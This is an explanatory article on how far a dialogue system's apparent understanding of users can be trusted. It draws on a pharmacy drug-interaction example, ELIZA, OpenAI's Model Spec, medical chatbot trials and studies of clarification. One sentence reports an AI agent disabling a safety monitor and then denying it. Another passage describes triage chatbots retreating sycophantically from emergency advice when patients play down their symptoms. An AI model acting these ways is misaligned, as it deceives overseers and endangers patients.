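# Criteria for relying on a dialogue system's apparent understanding

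## What does it mean for a dialogue system to understand a user reliably?

A dialogue system is a program that converses with people in ordinary language. People use these systems to draft letters, get advice, complete tasks on websites and ask questions of shops, banks and clinics. Most are now large language models that a company has trained to act as an assistant. Their replies usually fit the request, even when a customer types only half a sentence and misspells a word. The system then appears to have understood what the customer meant, and anyone who acts on its reply without checking it relies on this apparent understanding. Whether they should depends on what it means to understand a user, and on how often a system can fail to do so before the failures matter.

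### How a language model produces a reply

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A surrounding program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the function again, repeating this until the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply. Besides the user's last message, the input includes the earlier conversation, instructions from the company that runs the service, and often notes saved from past conversations or records from a database. Many current systems also use the same procedure to generate a long stretch of working before the reply that the user sees.

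The model usually picks words partly at random, so the same message can get different replies. Suppose a customer asks a question and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7 as the first word and "Which" a probability of 0.3. On average, seven customers in ten get an answer and three get a question back, because the rest of each reply follows from the first word. Operators can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called the temperature. Halving it squares the odds, so probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 become about 0.84 and 0.16. Even without randomness, two customers who type the same words may get different replies, because the parts of the input they cannot see differ.

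Developers first adjust a model's parameters until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. A model with only this training continues documents, so it may follow a customer's question with three more questions, because many web pages are lists of questions. Developers then train it on conversations in which an assistant answers well, and on scores that people or other models give to its replies, so that high-scoring replies become more likely. This second stage makes the model answer questions, ask them and decline requests as an assistant would. It also rewards replies for how they look to the scorer, and a scorer who doesn't know the customer's circumstances may not be able to tell whether a reply fits them or only sounds as if it does.

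### Four things that "understanding the user" can mean

Suppose a customer asks the chat assistant on a pharmacy's website about paracetamol, then about ibuprofen, puts the ibuprofen in the basket, and types, "Can I take these with my heart tablets?" The pharmacy has a record of the customer's prescription for apixaban, an anticoagulant that helps prevent strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat. Taking ibuprofen with apixaban raises the risk of serious bleeding, so paracetamol is usually the safer painkiller for this customer.

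The assistant has to work out that "these" refers to the ibuprofen tablets and "my heart tablets" to the apixaban. If it takes "these" to mean the paracetamol instead, it can get every later step right and still give the customer a yes about the wrong medicine.

The system must also identify what the user is requesting. Here, the user says "Can I take" to ask whether the combination is safe, but someone could use the same words to ask about timing. An assistant that identifies both medicines correctly may still miss the safety question and reply that they are best taken with food and a full glass of water.

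It is harder to tell what the user knows and wants from the message alone. The reply that NSAIDs increase haemorrhagic risk in patients on factor Xa inhibitors is true and answers the right question about the right medicines. But the customer doesn't know that ibuprofen is an NSAID, and wants to be rid of a backache by tonight. A plainer reply, that ibuprofen and apixaban should not be taken together, can also go wrong if it stops there, because some people would take the ibuprofen and skip the apixaban for a day, which raises their risk of the stroke that apixaban is meant to prevent.

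Finally, the system's actions have to match what it says. The assistant would fail here if it correctly recommended paracetamol and offered to change the order, but after the user agreed, it deleted the apixaban refill and left the ibuprofen in the basket.

Errors can also cancel out. An assistant that took "heart tablets" to mean warfarin, a different anticoagulant, would still warn against the ibuprofen, and the warning would be correct. One good answer is therefore weak evidence about which of these things the system managed. (None of them depends on whether a machine is conscious.)

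Understanding a customer is also different from knowing pharmacology. An assistant with a flawless table of drug interactions can misunderstand the customer and look up the wrong row, while one that fully understands the customer's situation can give a bad answer because its table has no entry for apixaban. These faults need different tests and different repairs. A pharmacology exam names both drugs in the question and requires no inference about the person asking, so a high score is good evidence that the table is accurate but weak evidence that the assistant can work out what a customer means by "these".

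### When understanding counts as reliable

A dialogue system understands users reliably if its apparent understanding holds across a stated range of users, requests and conditions, with failures no more frequent than a stated rate ε. The scope of this claim, D, is that range together with how often each kind of input occurs in it. The claim is then that a message drawn from D gets a failing reply with probability at most ε. This probability accounts for chance both in who asks what and in which reply the model produces. No result could count against the claim "Our assistant understands our customers", because it specifies neither D nor ε.

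The stakes determine what ε should be. If the pharmacy's assistant handles 20,000 questions a month and misreads 1% of them, it misreads 200. If the questions are about opening hours, up to 200 people make a wasted trip. If they are about medicines, and one misreading in twenty leads somebody to take a harmful combination, ten customers a month are harmed. The 1% failure rate is acceptable only in the first case. Safeguards also affect what ε should be, since a pharmacist who reviews each order before it goes out will catch some of the ten harmful errors.

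The frequencies in the scope matter because an average error rate can hide which users the assistant misreads most often. Suppose 95% of messages come from fluent writers, whom the assistant misreads 0.5% of the time, and 5% come from people still learning the language, whom it misreads 15% of the time. The overall rate is about 1.2%, even though the assistant misreads roughly one in seven messages from the learners. A pharmacy that opens a branch in a district with many recent immigrants changes D, so the 1.2% rate no longer applies to its customers.

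### ELIZA

People credited a program with understanding long before any program understood much. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a program that sent typed replies to sentences a person entered at a remote typewriter. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) explains the method in enough detail that a reader might well think "I could have written that".

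The program scanned a sentence from left to right for keywords, which could be ranked, and preferred the highest-ranking one. Once it had found a keyword, it deleted whatever came after the next comma or full stop. Each keyword had templates for taking a sentence apart and recipes for building a reply. The template (0 YOU 0 ME), where 0 stands for any number of words, splits "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The recipe (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU) puts the third piece into a stock phrase, and the program types "What makes you think I hate you". It would have treated any other word in place of "hate" the same way. Weizenbaum compared the procedure to a foreigner with little English who hears "I am very unhappy these days", understands only "I am", and sympathetically asks how long the speaker has been very unhappy these days.

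When a message contained no keyword, the program typed an empty remark or returned to something the user had said earlier. Weizenbaum's sample conversation ends with the second kind of reply. A woman has been talking about her father, who is afraid of everybody, and types "Bullies". The program asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here. This line looks the most perceptive in the exchange, but the program produced it because her message contained no keyword. Weizenbaum did not embellish the conversation for print. According to *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025), researchers found the original code in his archives and ran it with the 1966 rules, and it reproduced the conversation in all but two places.

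Those rules sat in a separate script, DOCTOR, which imitated a psychotherapist of the Rogerian school, the kind who reflects patients' statements back at them. Weizenbaum picked a therapist because a therapist is free to seem ignorant of the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient supposes that the psychiatrist has some purpose in asking, and goes on feeling heard. The background knowledge and insight that people attribute to their partner are, in Weizenbaum's words, "the speaker's contribution to the conversation". Behind a pharmacy counter the trick fails at once. A rule like the one that turned "my boyfriend made me come here" into "your boyfriend made you come here" would meet the customer's question with "your heart tablets". (Even that assumes the customer left off the question mark, which the MIT computer treated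 as a command to delete the line.)

Users' reactions to ELIZA alarmed Weizenbaum. By his account, his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program alone, and IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* takes its title from this sort of request. People who knew how ELIZA worked still attributed understanding to it, although he had written in 1966 that a program's magic crumbles away once someone explains its workings. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he wrote that very short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The tendency to read far more understanding into a computer's words than they warrant is now called the "ELIZA effect". Users can do this without mistaking the program for a human, which is the error the Turing test is designed to detect.

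Users also helped the program appear to understand them. The sociologist Sherry Turkle, who popularised the term, observed in the 1980s that many users avoided questions they knew would make the program talk nonsense. Their conversations went well partly for this reason, so their good impression applied to a much narrower range of questions than they probably supposed.

Weizenbaum's daughter Miriam has objected to the story about the secretary. In her view, the secretary needed somewhere to put her feelings and had found it, but Weizenbaum saw only foolishness. Her reading seems fair to the secretary. A system can comfort people without understanding them. Someone who wants comfort may lose little if the system doesn't understand them, but the pharmacy's customer would lose a good deal.

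In *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, Shrager (2024) argues that Weizenbaum meant to build a platform for research on how people interpret and misinterpret one another, and that fame turned it into a chatbot. If so, Weizenbaum may not have intended to fool anybody. Shrager quotes an interview in which Weizenbaum described cocktail-party talk, where people keep up conversations that they only half follow. Weizenbaum thought this was necessary and not cheating, because nobody can test understanding completely, even in serious discussion. Human speakers also settle for understanding that is good enough for their purpose, and they do some work, which linguists call grounding, to make sure they have it.

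So a person can feel understood by a program that has none of the four abilities the pharmacy needs, and the feeling alone is not enough to show that a program has them. ELIZA's lack of these abilities does not imply that today's language models lack them too, since they work in almost entirely different ways.

### What developers now promise

Companies have since made understanding an explicit aim. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The company calls faithfulness to intent "the foundation of this approach" in a statement published in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Its reason, given in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and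 beneficial AI*, is that its models now take more consequential actions and will meet situations that their instructions do not address.

OpenAI wants its models to avoid two opposite errors, according to passages quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases its users did not anticipate. At the pharmacy, such a model sells the ibuprofen without mentioning the apixaban, because the customer only clicked "buy". A model that "privately decides" what someone really wants substitutes its own judgement for theirs. It would replace the ibuprofen with paracetamol without telling the customer. OpenAI's own example is an angry email that the user might later regret sending. The model may raise the possibility of regret, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user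 has already made.

KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) summarises a new section of OpenAI's Model Spec on what a model may conclude from memories, files and earlier conversations. According to this summary, the model should keep what a user said separate from what it inferred, and should not treat a one-off request as a standing preference. If a case is unclear or sensitive, or a mistake would be serious, the model should state its assumption or ask. For instance, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user before paying a bill whose bank details have changed. By the same standard, the pharmacy's assistant should name the medicine it thinks the user means by "heart tablets", since the prescription on file may be two years old.

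All of this describes a target. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and KIberblick points out that only using the models can show how closely they follow it. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) discusses the new document alongside OpenAI's admission a week earlier that an agent had disabled a safety monitor and then denied it.

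The revision also blurs a distinction that matters for measuring understanding. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed misaligned goals, such as an assistant deleting all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop", separately from errors in carrying out a correctly understood task. The 2026 version, as Mowshowitz reports, puts both under failures that originate with the model. Mowshowitz would have kept them separate. The pharmacy would also want to separate them, because an assistant that misread the question needs a different fix from one that read it correctly and then deleted the wrong item. Mowshowitz's main complaint is that many of the Spec's new examples have several sufficient reasons for the same answer, so they give little guidance for the difficult cases, where the reasons conflict.

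## Can users tell when they have been understood?

Most people judge whether a chatbot has understood them by how the conversation felt. ELIZA made people feel understood without understanding them, so this feeling is sometimes wrong, but it can still be good evidence. Its value depends on how often people feel understood when the system has misread them.

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant misreads 1% of its customers, and 95% of the customers it reads correctly feel understood. If 90% of the misread customers also feel understood, a customer who feels understood still has a 0.95% chance of having been misread, so the feeling is almost no evidence of having been understood. If only 10% of misread customers feel understood, that chance drops to about 0.1%. A satisfaction survey would barely distinguish the two cases, since the share of all customers who feel understood is about 95% in the first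 and 94% in the second. Researchers can distinguish them by checking, in the same conversations, whether customers felt understood and whether the assistant misread them.

### Felt understanding and accuracy

*PAIR* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes an emotional-support agent that runs on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8. A user describes an event, and the agent estimates how pleasant the user's emotion is (valence), how worked up they are (arousal) and how much in control they feel (dominance). The agent then talks the event over with them and suggests something to do. Users rate their own emotion on the same three 9-point scales without seeing the estimates, and rate how well the agent understood them from 1 to 7. Nineteen American adults used the agent for two weeks and completed 1,093 sessions.

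Quan and colleagues found little correspondence between how understood users felt and how accurate the system's first estimates were. Felt understanding averaged 5.45 out of 7. The estimates missed users' own ratings by an average of 1.2 points for valence, 1.3 for dominance and 1.65 for arousal, and the arousal estimates correlated only weakly with the ratings (0.24). If users could sense these errors, felt understanding should have correlated negatively with their size. The 95% intervals for all three of these correlations include zero, and the most negative value in any of them is −0.165. Even a correlation that strong would account for less than 3% of the variation in the ranked ratings.

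Some of this may come from the study's methods. Most understanding ratings were high, which makes any correlation harder to see, and the participants were few, young and mostly used to AI. They were also rating a conversation rather than three numbers they never saw. A system can overestimate by two points how upset someone is and still recognise that she has quarrelled with her sister and wants to make up. The result shows that a high rating was poor evidence that PAIR had judged the emotion correctly, but not that people are generally unable to detect misunderstanding.

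In interviews, participants said they felt understood when the system clarified their situation and acknowledged their emotion before giving advice. Fourteen of the nineteen participants valued its follow-up questions, and one felt that the system had a good grasp after "going back and forth three, four times". The questions may have helped the system correct a poor first guess, which would partly justify the feeling. They may also have produced the feeling whether or not they improved the system's understanding, as ELIZA's questions did. Feeling more understood in a session was weakly correlated (0.13) with feeling better afterward, and either could have caused the other.

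Users' impressions sometimes agree with expert judgement. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared a plain chatbot with two versions of an agent that leads people step by step through preparing for a doctor's appointment. The study was offered to 5,960 adults on the Google Health App. Clinicians judged the structured agents' conversations more comprehensive and better suited to each patient, and the people who used those agents more often felt prepared and satisfied. But the clinicians rated all three systems about equally safe, so the study doesn't show whether users can detect differences in safety. The agreement is also between group averages, so a customer can't infer from it that their impression of a single conversation is right.

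Where safety does vary, users may even be more satisfied with the less safe reply. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested triage chatbots, which tell people how urgently they need care, on simulated patients. The chatbots at first recognised emergencies such as vaginal bleeding in pregnancy, but tended to back down when the patient minimised the symptom ("literally just a tiny amount"). The paper argues that a real user would find the softer reply helpful, and cites research by Cheng and colleagues in which people rated sycophantic replies as better and more trustworthy. Simulated patients can't confirm how real ones would feel, but if the argument is right, a company that trained its chatbot on user ratings would reward this error.

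### When the public used medical chatbots

The clearest evidence on how ordinary users interact with capable models comes from a randomised trial in Britain. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people short descriptions of a medical problem and asked them to act as though it were happening to them at home. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors had listed the conditions that a sensible person might suspect. Participants had to choose a course of action and name the conditions behind their choice. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National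 Health Service's.

Given the full text of a scenario, the models alone named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. They did no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

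The transcripts show that the models' advantage was lost at two points. In conversation with users, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of cases, a loss of roughly 26 percentage points before the user had an answer to judge. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. A further 34 points or more were lost between the conversation and the user's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that users then wrote down, 38.7% were correct, so users would have done nearly as well by picking from the models' suggestions at random.

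Users may have little evidence of whether a dialogue system has understood them. Two people with the same scenario, a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain, which can kill within hours), told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and pain from light. Only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o directed that person to emergency care. It told the other that it was sorry to hear this, suggested "a migraine or tension headache" (quoted in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, 2026) and recommended a dark, quiet room. That reply was sympathetic and fitted every symptom in the message, so someone who didn't know that sudden onset matters had no reason to feel misunderstood.

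Participants who had used GPT-4o did no better than the control group, but they were more likely to say they would recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes. When the researchers asked participants to justify their choices, one said that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

These results come from three models that developers have since replaced several times. Bean and colleagues collected the data between August and October 2024, released a preprint in April 2025, and published the trial in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. However, *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a Gavi article by one of the researchers, reports that triage studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain.

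Much of that newer evidence, however, comes from tests without users. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* gave OpenAI's health service 60 written cases. According to the summary in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), in more than half of the emergencies the service advised seeing a doctor within a day or two when the patient needed a hospital at once. A reply, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), argues that such failures depend partly on how the test poses the question. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) comes closer to testing the first breakdown seen in the trial. It rebuilt 500 cases from medical dialogues and similar sources so that information arrived a piece at a time, and tested 11 models on part of the set. When the models should have asked for more information,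 they did so only 33.5% of the time, even with a prompt that set out the task. Newer models may therefore still answer too early when a patient leaves something out, but these tests do not show whether patients now do better with them.

A Chinese trial could help settle the question. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* enrolled 6,360 people, nearly five times as many as the British trial, and finished in July 2025. It compared a search engine with a language model, which Veeva's listing identifies as DeepSeek. The registry entry describes the design but not the findings.

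### What simulated patients leave out

Microsoft obtained a much more favourable result using a different method, in a study of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO published in *Science* on 22 October 2026. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's own account, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), reports that MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against 36% for physicians with reference materials, and that it scored 80% against 47% on more typical emergency cases.

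This is a harder test than handing a model the whole scenario, because MAI-DxO has to work out what to ask. But real patients may forget when the headache started, misunderstand the question or play down the bleeding because the hospital is an hour away, and a simulated case does none of this. The test also ends at the diagnosis, while over half of the loss in the British trial came later, when people had to recognise the right suggestion and act on it. MAI-DxO's scores are strong evidence about diagnosis, but they provide little evidence about how well it would get information from real patients or whether those patients would recognise and follow the right suggestion.

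*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* uses the term "preformulation gap" for the missing work of turning what a patient is going through into a case that a doctor could diagnose. Doctors do this work by taking a history. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, which the paper cites, doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and history alone matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

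Replacing the patient with a second language model doesn't fill the gap either, at least with 2024 models. Bean and colleagues reran their trial with GPT-4o playing a patient who had no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants did. They also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action in either all ten runs or none. Their scores weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard when choosing what to do, and didn't predict which they would find hard when naming conditions. The same doubt applies to the simulated patients in *SIM-UT*, although that study used them to find failures, and a simulated patient can show that a failure is possible without showing how common it is.

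### Judging a system from one good answer

Users also form expectations about questions they haven't asked yet. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the rule behind these expectations the human generalization function. When people see whether somebody answered one question correctly, they use this rule to judge whether that person would answer a different question correctly. The researchers collected nearly 19,000 such judgements across 79 tasks and found that people generalise in consistent, predictable ways.

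The rule works fairly well for people because their abilities tend to go together in familiar ways. Someone who can explain how apixaban prevents clots can probably also tell you not to take ibuprofen with it. A language model's abilities are grouped differently, so it may give the same clear explanation and then take "these" to mean the wrong tablets. Having read the explanation, the customer has less reason to check.

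A better model can serve people worse if its successes lead them to trust it with questions it gets wrong. Suppose a user has 60 easy questions and 40 hard ones. A weak model can answer all the easy questions but none of the hard ones. The user sees it fail on a hard question, asks it only the easy ones and gets 60 right answers. A stronger model can answer 55 of the easy questions and 30 of the hard ones. The user sees it succeed on a hard question, asks it all 100 and gets 85 right answers and 15 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does five times as much harm as a right one does good, the weak model is worth 60 to this user and the strong one 10. These numbers are hypothetical, but Vafa and colleagues found that when the stakes were high, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people chose to give them.

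Switching to a weaker model may not be necessary. Users would do better with the stronger one if they knew which easy questions it gets wrong, but they won't learn that from a few good conversations.

### Greetings and expressed confidence

Tone affects reliance even when it carries no information about the answer. In *REL-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had people play a trivia game with several artificial agents. Players saw a question and the start of the agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...", but not the answer. They could either rely on the agent, winning a point if it was right and losing one if it was wrong, or say they would look up the answer later and score nothing.

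In a trivia game where points didn't affect players' pay, adding a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" to some of an agent's replies raised its perceived warmth by 33% on average and its perceived competence by 8%, but raised reliance by only 1.7%. Reliance differed by 30% between players who thought the agent was more competent and those who thought it was less competent, but this is a correlation and doesn't show that a greeting can change reliance by that much. Friendliness seems to affect what people think of a system much more than how much they rely on it, at least in this game.

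Players relied less on a moderately confident phrase, such as "I believe it's...", when the agent had usually sounded certain in earlier replies than when it had usually sounded unsure. The phrase sounds like a warning when it comes from an agent that usually sounds certain. Making a system sound surer in general would therefore also change how people react to its cautious answers, even if the wording of those answers stayed the same.

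### Misunderstandings that users notice

Users do catch some errors. Eight of PAIR's users said that it misjudged how strong their feelings were, and one distinguished venting from being angry. Twelve said that it forgot things they had told it, and one found it treating an event from three days earlier as current. In the British trial, Llama 3 at first misinterpreted the symptoms of renal colic (pain from a kidney stone), but the user redirected it and reached the right conclusion. Participants in that trial were also more confident about urgency when they had judged it correctly, so their impressions were somewhat informative.

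In most of these cases, the system's reply revealed a belief about something the user knew better, such as their mood, what happened on Tuesday, or where it hurts. Users have difficulty noticing when the system has failed to ask a relevant question, or when its conclusion would be right if the symptoms they mentioned were the only ones that mattered.

Complaints in ordinary use are harder to interpret. Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, searched more than 84,000 ChatGPT and Gemini conversations about money and health from 2025 for users who repeated a request or said that a reply made no sense. Such signs can help a company find conversations that went badly, but the user may have had trouble with a reply that answered the right question and was just long or obscure. Users who are misunderstood but satisfied leave no such signs.

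Users who notice an error can't always fix it, either. Nine of PAIR's users said that their corrections didn't last, or that they eventually stopped making them. Others adapted to the system. One toned down her wording so that it wouldn't overreact, and another learned to state their emotion outright. Users rated PAIR as more helpful over the two weeks, but its errors about how pleasant they felt didn't reliably decline. One participant said she couldn't tell whether the system had improved or she had become better at using it. If she had become better at using it, a new user may not share her good impression, because they would still type the things she had learned to avoid.

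A pharmacy can make some errors easier to notice by having its assistant name the drug in its answer. If a customer asks whether they can take "these" with apixaban, meaning ibuprofen, the assistant might think they mean paracetamol. The customer couldn't detect the mistake from the reply "Yes, that's fine", but could from "Yes, you can take paracetamol with apixaban", even without knowing any pharmacology.

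## How is understanding checked within a conversation?

An assistant that names the drug in its answer gives the customer a chance to notice a mistake. People constantly do the same for one another as part of grounding. Clark and Schaefer (1989) based their account of how grounding works in *Contributing to Discourse* on transcripts of casual British conversations that researchers had secretly recorded.

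On their account, asking a question takes more than saying the words. In one transcript, a man asks "how much does Norman get off", and his partner says "pardon". The man repeats the question and gets the answer "oh, only Friday and Monday". Only when he doesn't object to this answer can they both assume that the question was understood. If his partner had named a monthly salary, the man would have known that the question had been misunderstood.

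In this theory, a speaker presents some words, and the listener accepts them by giving evidence of having understood. They continue until both believe that the listener has understood well enough for their current purposes. Clark and Schaefer call this the grounding criterion. How much evidence they need depends on the purpose. Clark and Brennan (1991) report in *Grounding in Communication* that callers to British directory enquiries read the telephone number back to the operator more than 70% of the time, which hardly anybody does with gossip. Brennan gives another example in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, where a man arranging to meet a friend will want stronger evidence if he hates being stood up in public.

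Clark and Brennan point out that people look for positive evidence of understanding. If they only watched for signs of misunderstanding, they would accept a lot that they had little reason to accept. Someone reading a smooth reply from a chatbot often sees no such signs and has little other reason to believe that it understood.

### Ranking the evidence

Clark and Schaefer rank a listener's evidence of understanding roughly from weakest to strongest: continued attention, a relevant next turn, an acknowledgement such as "uh huh", a paraphrase, and a word-for-word repetition. The order is debatable, since Clark and Brennan call a relevant next turn "excellent" evidence. A better test for a dialogue system is how likely it would be to give the same reply if it had misunderstood.

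By that measure, a bare "Yes, I understand" is almost no evidence of understanding, because it could follow any message. Repeating the customer's words isn't much better. In speech, repetition shows that the listener heard correctly, which matters for a telephone number. Typed words reach the program intact, so there is no mishearing to rule out, and ELIZA could repeat them with the pronouns changed without understanding them.

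An answer that fits what the speaker meant is better evidence of understanding, unless it would also fit the other readings. For example, "No, they raise your risk of bleeding" fits a question about ibuprofen but not one about paracetamol.

The best evidence is a paraphrase that commits the system to one reading. If the assistant writes "You'd like to know whether ibuprofen is safe with apixaban", it has probably taken "these" to mean the ibuprofen rather than the paracetamol, and the customer can correct any mistake before acting on the answer. People do this too, as when a speaker in one of Clark and Brennan's transcripts mentions a young gentleman from the park and his partner asks whether he means Joe Wright. Giving the name shows that the partner has worked out who it is, which repeating "the young gentleman" would not show.

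### Restatements by a model

A pharmacist who paraphrases a request correctly will probably fill it correctly too. A correct paraphrase from a language model is weaker evidence that it will act correctly. After paraphrasing, the model generates its answer or order from the whole conversation, including the paraphrase, so the two may not match. Its training also rewarded replies that look good, so it may paraphrase a request well even when it acts on it badly.

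*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) turned tasks with checkable answers into conversations in which the user revises or withdraws parts of the request. Across 627 cases, the mean score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the conversations contained more outdated information. Eight models also solved fewer tasks completely when they had to work out the final request from such a conversation than when they received it in a single message. Giving the models a correct statement of the final request helped, but they still did worse than with the single message. A correct summary of the request therefore doesn't guarantee a correct result.

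When a customer asks an assistant to replace ibuprofen with paracetamol in an order, the basket page is better evidence of the change than the assistant's confirmation, provided that ordinary shop software builds the page from the order itself. The customer shouldn't rely on the confirmation alone, but it is still useful because it can expose a misreading before the assistant changes the order.

### Repair

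Linguists call it "repair" when people fix misunderstandings as they talk. In another of Clark and Schaefer's transcripts, one speaker asks who "evaluates" a property, and his partner answers that the building society's surveyor does. "No, I meant who decides what price it'll go on the market," he says. He could correct her because her answer was specific enough to show that she had misunderstood his question.

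Speakers count on repair when they choose their words. Clark and Brennan argue that people try to minimise their joint effort, so a speaker will often offer a rough phrase and let the listener ask if it isn't enough. The customer who says "my heart tablets" can't remember the name apixaban and assumes that anybody who needs it will ask. That is sensible with a pharmacist, but an assistant that guesses instead of asking may pick the wrong drug.

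Misunderstandings are harder to repair in a typed conversation, because typing takes more effort than speaking and a typist can't slip in a well-timed "uh huh". A long reply takes the company almost no effort, but the customer has to read it and then type an objection. Two buttons marked "ibuprofen" and "paracetamol" would make the correction nearly effortless.

How often users attempt repairs also depends on the task. Wang and colleagues found fewer signs of repair when users wanted a simple fact than when they wanted research, a comparison or a personal analysis. A company that compares two services by counting such signs may therefore be partly measuring how hard the users' questions are.

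### When a question is worth asking

Suppose the assistant thinks there is an 80% chance that "these" means the paracetamol and a 20% chance that it means the ibuprofen. Let L be the cost of answering on the wrong reading and c the cost of asking a question. If the assistant answers on the likelier reading, the expected cost is 0.2 × L. If it asks, and the customer's reply settles the matter, the cost is c. Asking pays when

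0.2 × L > c,

that is, when the wrong reading costs more than five times as much as the question. If the likeliest reading has probability p, the condition is (1 − p) × L > c.

Suppose a clarifying question takes a customer ten seconds to answer. Someone who types "plasters" probably wants fabric ones, but there is a 20% chance that they want waterproof ones, and a wrong guess means 20 seconds of scrolling. Guessing wastes four seconds on average, which is less than asking would take, so the assistant should show the fabric plasters. With the same 20% chance of error, asking is better if a mistake would be worse than losing 50 seconds. A wrong "yes" about ibuprofen and apixaban could lead to a serious bleed, which is far worse than that, so the assistant should ask. Even if it were 99% sure of its reading, asking would be worthwhile whenever a mistake was worse than losing about 17 minutes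 of the customer's time.

The harm from a mistake also depends on which medicine the customer meant. If the assistant judges that the customer more likely meant the ibuprofen, it will answer "no". A customer who meant the paracetamol may then go without a painkiller, which is unpleasant but much less dangerous. The same 80% and 20% probabilities can therefore justify asking a question in one case and not in the other.

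A question that resolves the ambiguity with probability q removes only that share of the expected loss, so it is worth asking when q × 0.2 × L > c. q is low for "Do you mean the NSAID?" because the customer doesn't know the term, and high for "Do you mean the ibuprofen in your basket?"

When a question has only two readings, answering both is often better than asking or guessing. "Paracetamol is usually fine with apixaban, but don't take ibuprofen with it" takes a few seconds to read. This doesn't work when there are many readings. The assistant can't list every heart medicine the customer might be taking, so if its records are out of date, it should ask.

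All of this requires probabilities that match how often the assistant is right, which the pharmacy would have to test separately. It also requires somebody to set L. In Clark and Brennan's hypothetical example, a father keeps checking that his five-year-old has understood a game after the boy thinks he has. The pharmacy is in a similar position, because it knows better than the customer how serious a mistake could be.

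### How often models ask

Models that can point out an ambiguity often answer as if it weren't there. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models flagged roughly 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When given only the questions, the models nearly always answered. The Claude models asked clarifying questions most often, but in at most about 5% of their replies to ambiguous questions.

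Su and Cardie conclude that the models recognise ambiguity but don't show it. The evidence for recognition is weaker than the 60–80% suggests, because most models did worse on the clear questions, and some wrongly called more than 60% of them ambiguous. A model that labels nearly every question ambiguous will be right about most of the ambiguous ones. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, labelling around 90% of the clear questions correctly but at most 27% of the ambiguous ones.

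In some cases, the study's design also helps explain the low rate of asking. The researchers had told the models to answer, and their scheme had no separate category for a reply that states its assumption, such as "In the 1982 film, it was...". Such a reply lets the user correct the assumption without adding a turn to the conversation.

When Su and Cardie supplied relevant Wikipedia passages with each question, the models answered more accurately and asked clarifying questions even less often. The pharmacy's assistant receives drug leaflets and prescription records with each message. These contain the facts about ibuprofen, but they can't show which tablets the customer means.

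### Whether asking leads to the right answer

Developers can train a model to request clarification when a question is ambiguous. Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, did this with two small models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using conversations about company accounts. In one conversation, the user wants the net sales from "cream and other", the assistant asks which year, and the user replies 2018 and 2019. Training raised the share of ambiguous turns on which the models requested clarification from 0.3% to 68% for Llama and from 5% to 71% for Qwen. Both still answered about 99% of the clear questions directly. But after correctly requesting clarification, Llama gave the correct final answer only 28% of the time, and Qwen only 18%.

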